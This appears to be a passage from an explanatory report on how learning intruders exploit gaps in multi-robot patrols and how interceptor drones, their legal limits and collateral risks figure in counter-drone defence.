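An intruder with perfect knowledge of the patrol is a worst case. In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) tested an intruder that starts without knowing the patrol's method and has only 5, 20 or 60 minutes to watch, choose a place and finish its attack. The attack succeeds if no robot visits that place for 30, 90 or 180 seconds.

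The intruder trains a small neural network as it watches. The network's inputs are the time since each place was last visited, how near the robots are, and how fast they are approaching. The intruder can collect training examples without attacking. If it watches a place from noon and no robot comes in the next 90 seconds, it knows that a 90-second attack at noon would have worked. It waits until at least half its time has passed, then attacks when the network predicts success.

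The group replayed recordings of simulated patrols by 1 to 12 robots on three maps. The table shows how often each kind of intruder succeeded, averaged over all the settings:

| Intruder | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks at a random time and place | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| Attacks the first place it sees a robot leave | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Earlier learning method | 47% | 51% | 56% |
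| New learning method | 60% | 71% | 76% |
| Knows everything in advance | 94% | 96% | 97% |

The last row is an upper limit, because the intruder in it even knew the robots' future random choices. It shows that nearly every patrol left a gap somewhere.

The new learning intruder succeeded in 91% of attacks against a single robot and 44% against twelve. Its success rate also fell from 88% for 30-second attacks to 49% for three-minute attacks. Making a door or safe slower to open could therefore protect a building about as well as buying several more robots.

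Attacking right behind a robot, the winning tactic at the fence, did worse than attacking at random. On these maps, robots often went straight back to a place they had just left. The results also varied with the way the patrol chose its next destination:

| Patrol method | Random intruder | Intruder that follows a robot | New learning intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP: robots bid for places to visit | 42% | 57% | 64% |
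| ER: robots estimate which visits are most valuable | 52% | 42% | 66% |
| CBLS: robots learn from experience | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Random choice among neighbouring places | 60% | 25% | 74% |

The random patrol did worst against the learning intruder, which seems to contradict Agmon and colleagues. But their robots stay evenly spaced around a ring and use carefully chosen probabilities, while the robots in the random patrol wandered around a building and sometimes left large areas empty for a long time. The intruder couldn't predict the robots' next turns, but it could see when none of them was nearby. A patrol therefore has to cover the area well before unpredictability helps much.

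Ward and colleagues also recorded three real robots patrolling an office at random and tested the intruders on 25 recordings of 20 minutes each. The learning intruder succeeded in 92% of 30-second attacks, 84% of 90-second attacks and 68% of three-minute attacks, compared with 80%, 72% and 56% for the random intruder. Each difference amounts to only three recordings, and the intruder that followed a robot did better than both in 30-second attacks, succeeding in 100% of them. The office test therefore confirms that the patrol was weak, but it does not show that learning made the intruder much stronger.

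In both tests the intruder always knew every robot's position and could appear anywhere unnoticed. A robot hiding in a corridor would see much less. But the recorded patrols could not react to the intruder, and it only watched. An attacking robot could also block an aisle to delay a patrol and create the gap it needs.

### Interceptor drones in 2026

The largest real pursuit games between robots are taking place over Ukraine. Russia attacks with Shaheds, Iranian-designed one-way attack drones, and Ukraine flies small interceptor drones into them. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), an analysis by Ukrainian data journalists, reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% from February to March 2026. By May, interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones.

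In *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything*, Livingstone (2026) reports that Ukraine first used Merops, an American interceptor drone, against Shaheds in June 2024, and that Poland and Romania have since fielded it. Lithuania ordered 48 in April 2026. The US Army bought 13,000 in eight days after Iran began launching drones at American positions in late February. At $15,000 each, they cost about $195 million, less than 65 of the Patriot missiles the US had been using against the same drones.

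Brett Velicovich, the president of the American maker Powerus, told Terrill (2026, *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors*) that most interceptors in Ukraine still have human pilots. Powerus's own interceptors differ in how much they rely on a pilot. A pilot flies the first version throughout. The second launches toward a target found by radar, but a pilot has to complete the attack. The third, presented in October 2026, is meant to find and strike the target without a pilot. Velicovich has a product to sell to armies that lack skilled pilots, so his account of the market is not impartial.

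### What the interception figures measure

Official figures show how much the target's speed matters. In the summer of 2026, Russia sharply increased its use of jet-powered Shaheds, which are faster than the propeller-driven ones. Harasym and colleagues put the number launched at about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. The table shows the share that Ukraine says it stopped:

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered | Propeller-driven |
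|---|---|---|
| September | About 55% | – |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |
| 6 December | At least 80% | 95% to 100% |

The October rates come from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, which reports 4,859 destroyed out of 6,473 launched. The November figures come from Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, gives President Zelensky's September figure and the latest estimate, from commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi.

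The pursuit model helps explain the difference between the two types. An interceptor can chase a slower drone from behind, but it has to wait in the path of a faster one, which requires earlier warning and leaves little chance of a second attempt. In one respect, real interception is easier than the pursuit game, because a drone flying to a fixed target may not react to its pursuer.

These percentages cover all of Ukraine's air defences, including missiles, guns, aircraft and electronic warfare, so they don't measure how well interceptor drones work. Drapatyi credits F-16 fighters with 40% of the jet-powered drones brought down. The percentages also come from one side in a war, and Drapatyi's are round numbers from a press conference. The count of 3,500 drones does refer to interceptors, but a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

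The best official evidence for a single product comes from US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who told Congress in April 2026 that Merops had brought down Iranian Shaheds aimed at American troops. His testimony confirms that Merops has worked in combat, but doesn't show how often it fails. Lithuania bought Merops interceptors without competitive bidding, so the purchase is not evidence that Merops is better than its rivals.

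Demonstrations are even weaker evidence of reliability. The organisers usually know when the target will come and from where, and they can choose good weather, a single drone that doesn't dodge, and their best pilots. Velicovich says the US ran into this problem early in the war with Iran, when it sent Ukrainian interceptors to the Middle East without the experienced crews that had made them effective. A useful trial would report every launch, including failures, and use several targets that arrive without warning. An autonomous interceptor would also need to be tested with harmless aircraft in the area, to show that it leaves them alone.

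### Who may disable a hostile robot

Outside a war zone, most warehouse and stadium owners may not use an interceptor. US law treats drones as aircraft, and destroying an aircraft can be a federal crime, even over the defender's own land. Private jamming is also illegal. Congress has made exceptions for the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security at certain sites and events. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence law that took effect in December 2025, extended similar powers to state and local police and prison agencies whose staff have completed the required training. Everyone else has to call one of these authorities.

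The EU has no common rule on who may bring down a drone. Its main drone regulation, 2019/947, governs how operators may fly. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so national law governs this and generally reserves the use of force against drones for the police and armed forces. A security company that works in several countries therefore can't assume that the same countermeasures are legal in all of them.

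Authorities also have few gentler options. Manufacturers program many drones to stay out of permanent no-fly zones, such as those around airports. But police may close the airspace over a crowd at short notice, and *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) points out that there are few ways to enforce such a closure if a drone's user is malicious or an attacker has taken it over. The paper examines how a regulator could gain the technical means to enforce these rules on the drone itself.

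These aviation laws don't cover robots on the ground, which are legally closer to ordinary property. Section 228 of the German Civil Code lets a person damage someone else's property to avert a danger it poses, if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. This would probably cover knocking over a delivery robot that is about to hit a child, but not smashing one that is blocking a doorway. Taking control of the robot by radio might be less destructive, but it could break laws against hacking. The robot's owner may also be innocent, if somebody else has hijacked it.

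### Debris and mistaken identity

A drone that loses power over a crowd remains dangerous. If an interceptor disables a drone flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 100 metres, the drone lands almost 70 metres further on at about 170 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance. The interceptor may fall too. Catching the drone in a net and carrying it away avoids most of this danger. Herding would too, if it worked outside a simulation.

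Shots that miss can also cause damage where they land. In September 2025, a missile that a Polish F-16 fired at a Russian drone reportedly hit a house in the village of Wyryki. Nobody was hurt.

The defender may also misidentify what it has seen. In late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 reports of mysterious drones, mostly over New Jersey. The FBI and three other federal agencies concluded that people had seen a mixture of lawful drones, ordinary planes and helicopters, and stars. An interceptor sent after one of those planes could have killed everyone on board.

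Remote ID can't establish whether a drone is hostile, because a hostile drone could broadcast a harmless drone's identity. A person can check through the interceptor's camera before the interceptor strikes, but if this takes ten seconds, an attacker moving at 6 metres per second gets 60 metres closer to the site. The defender therefore has to detect it that much farther away.
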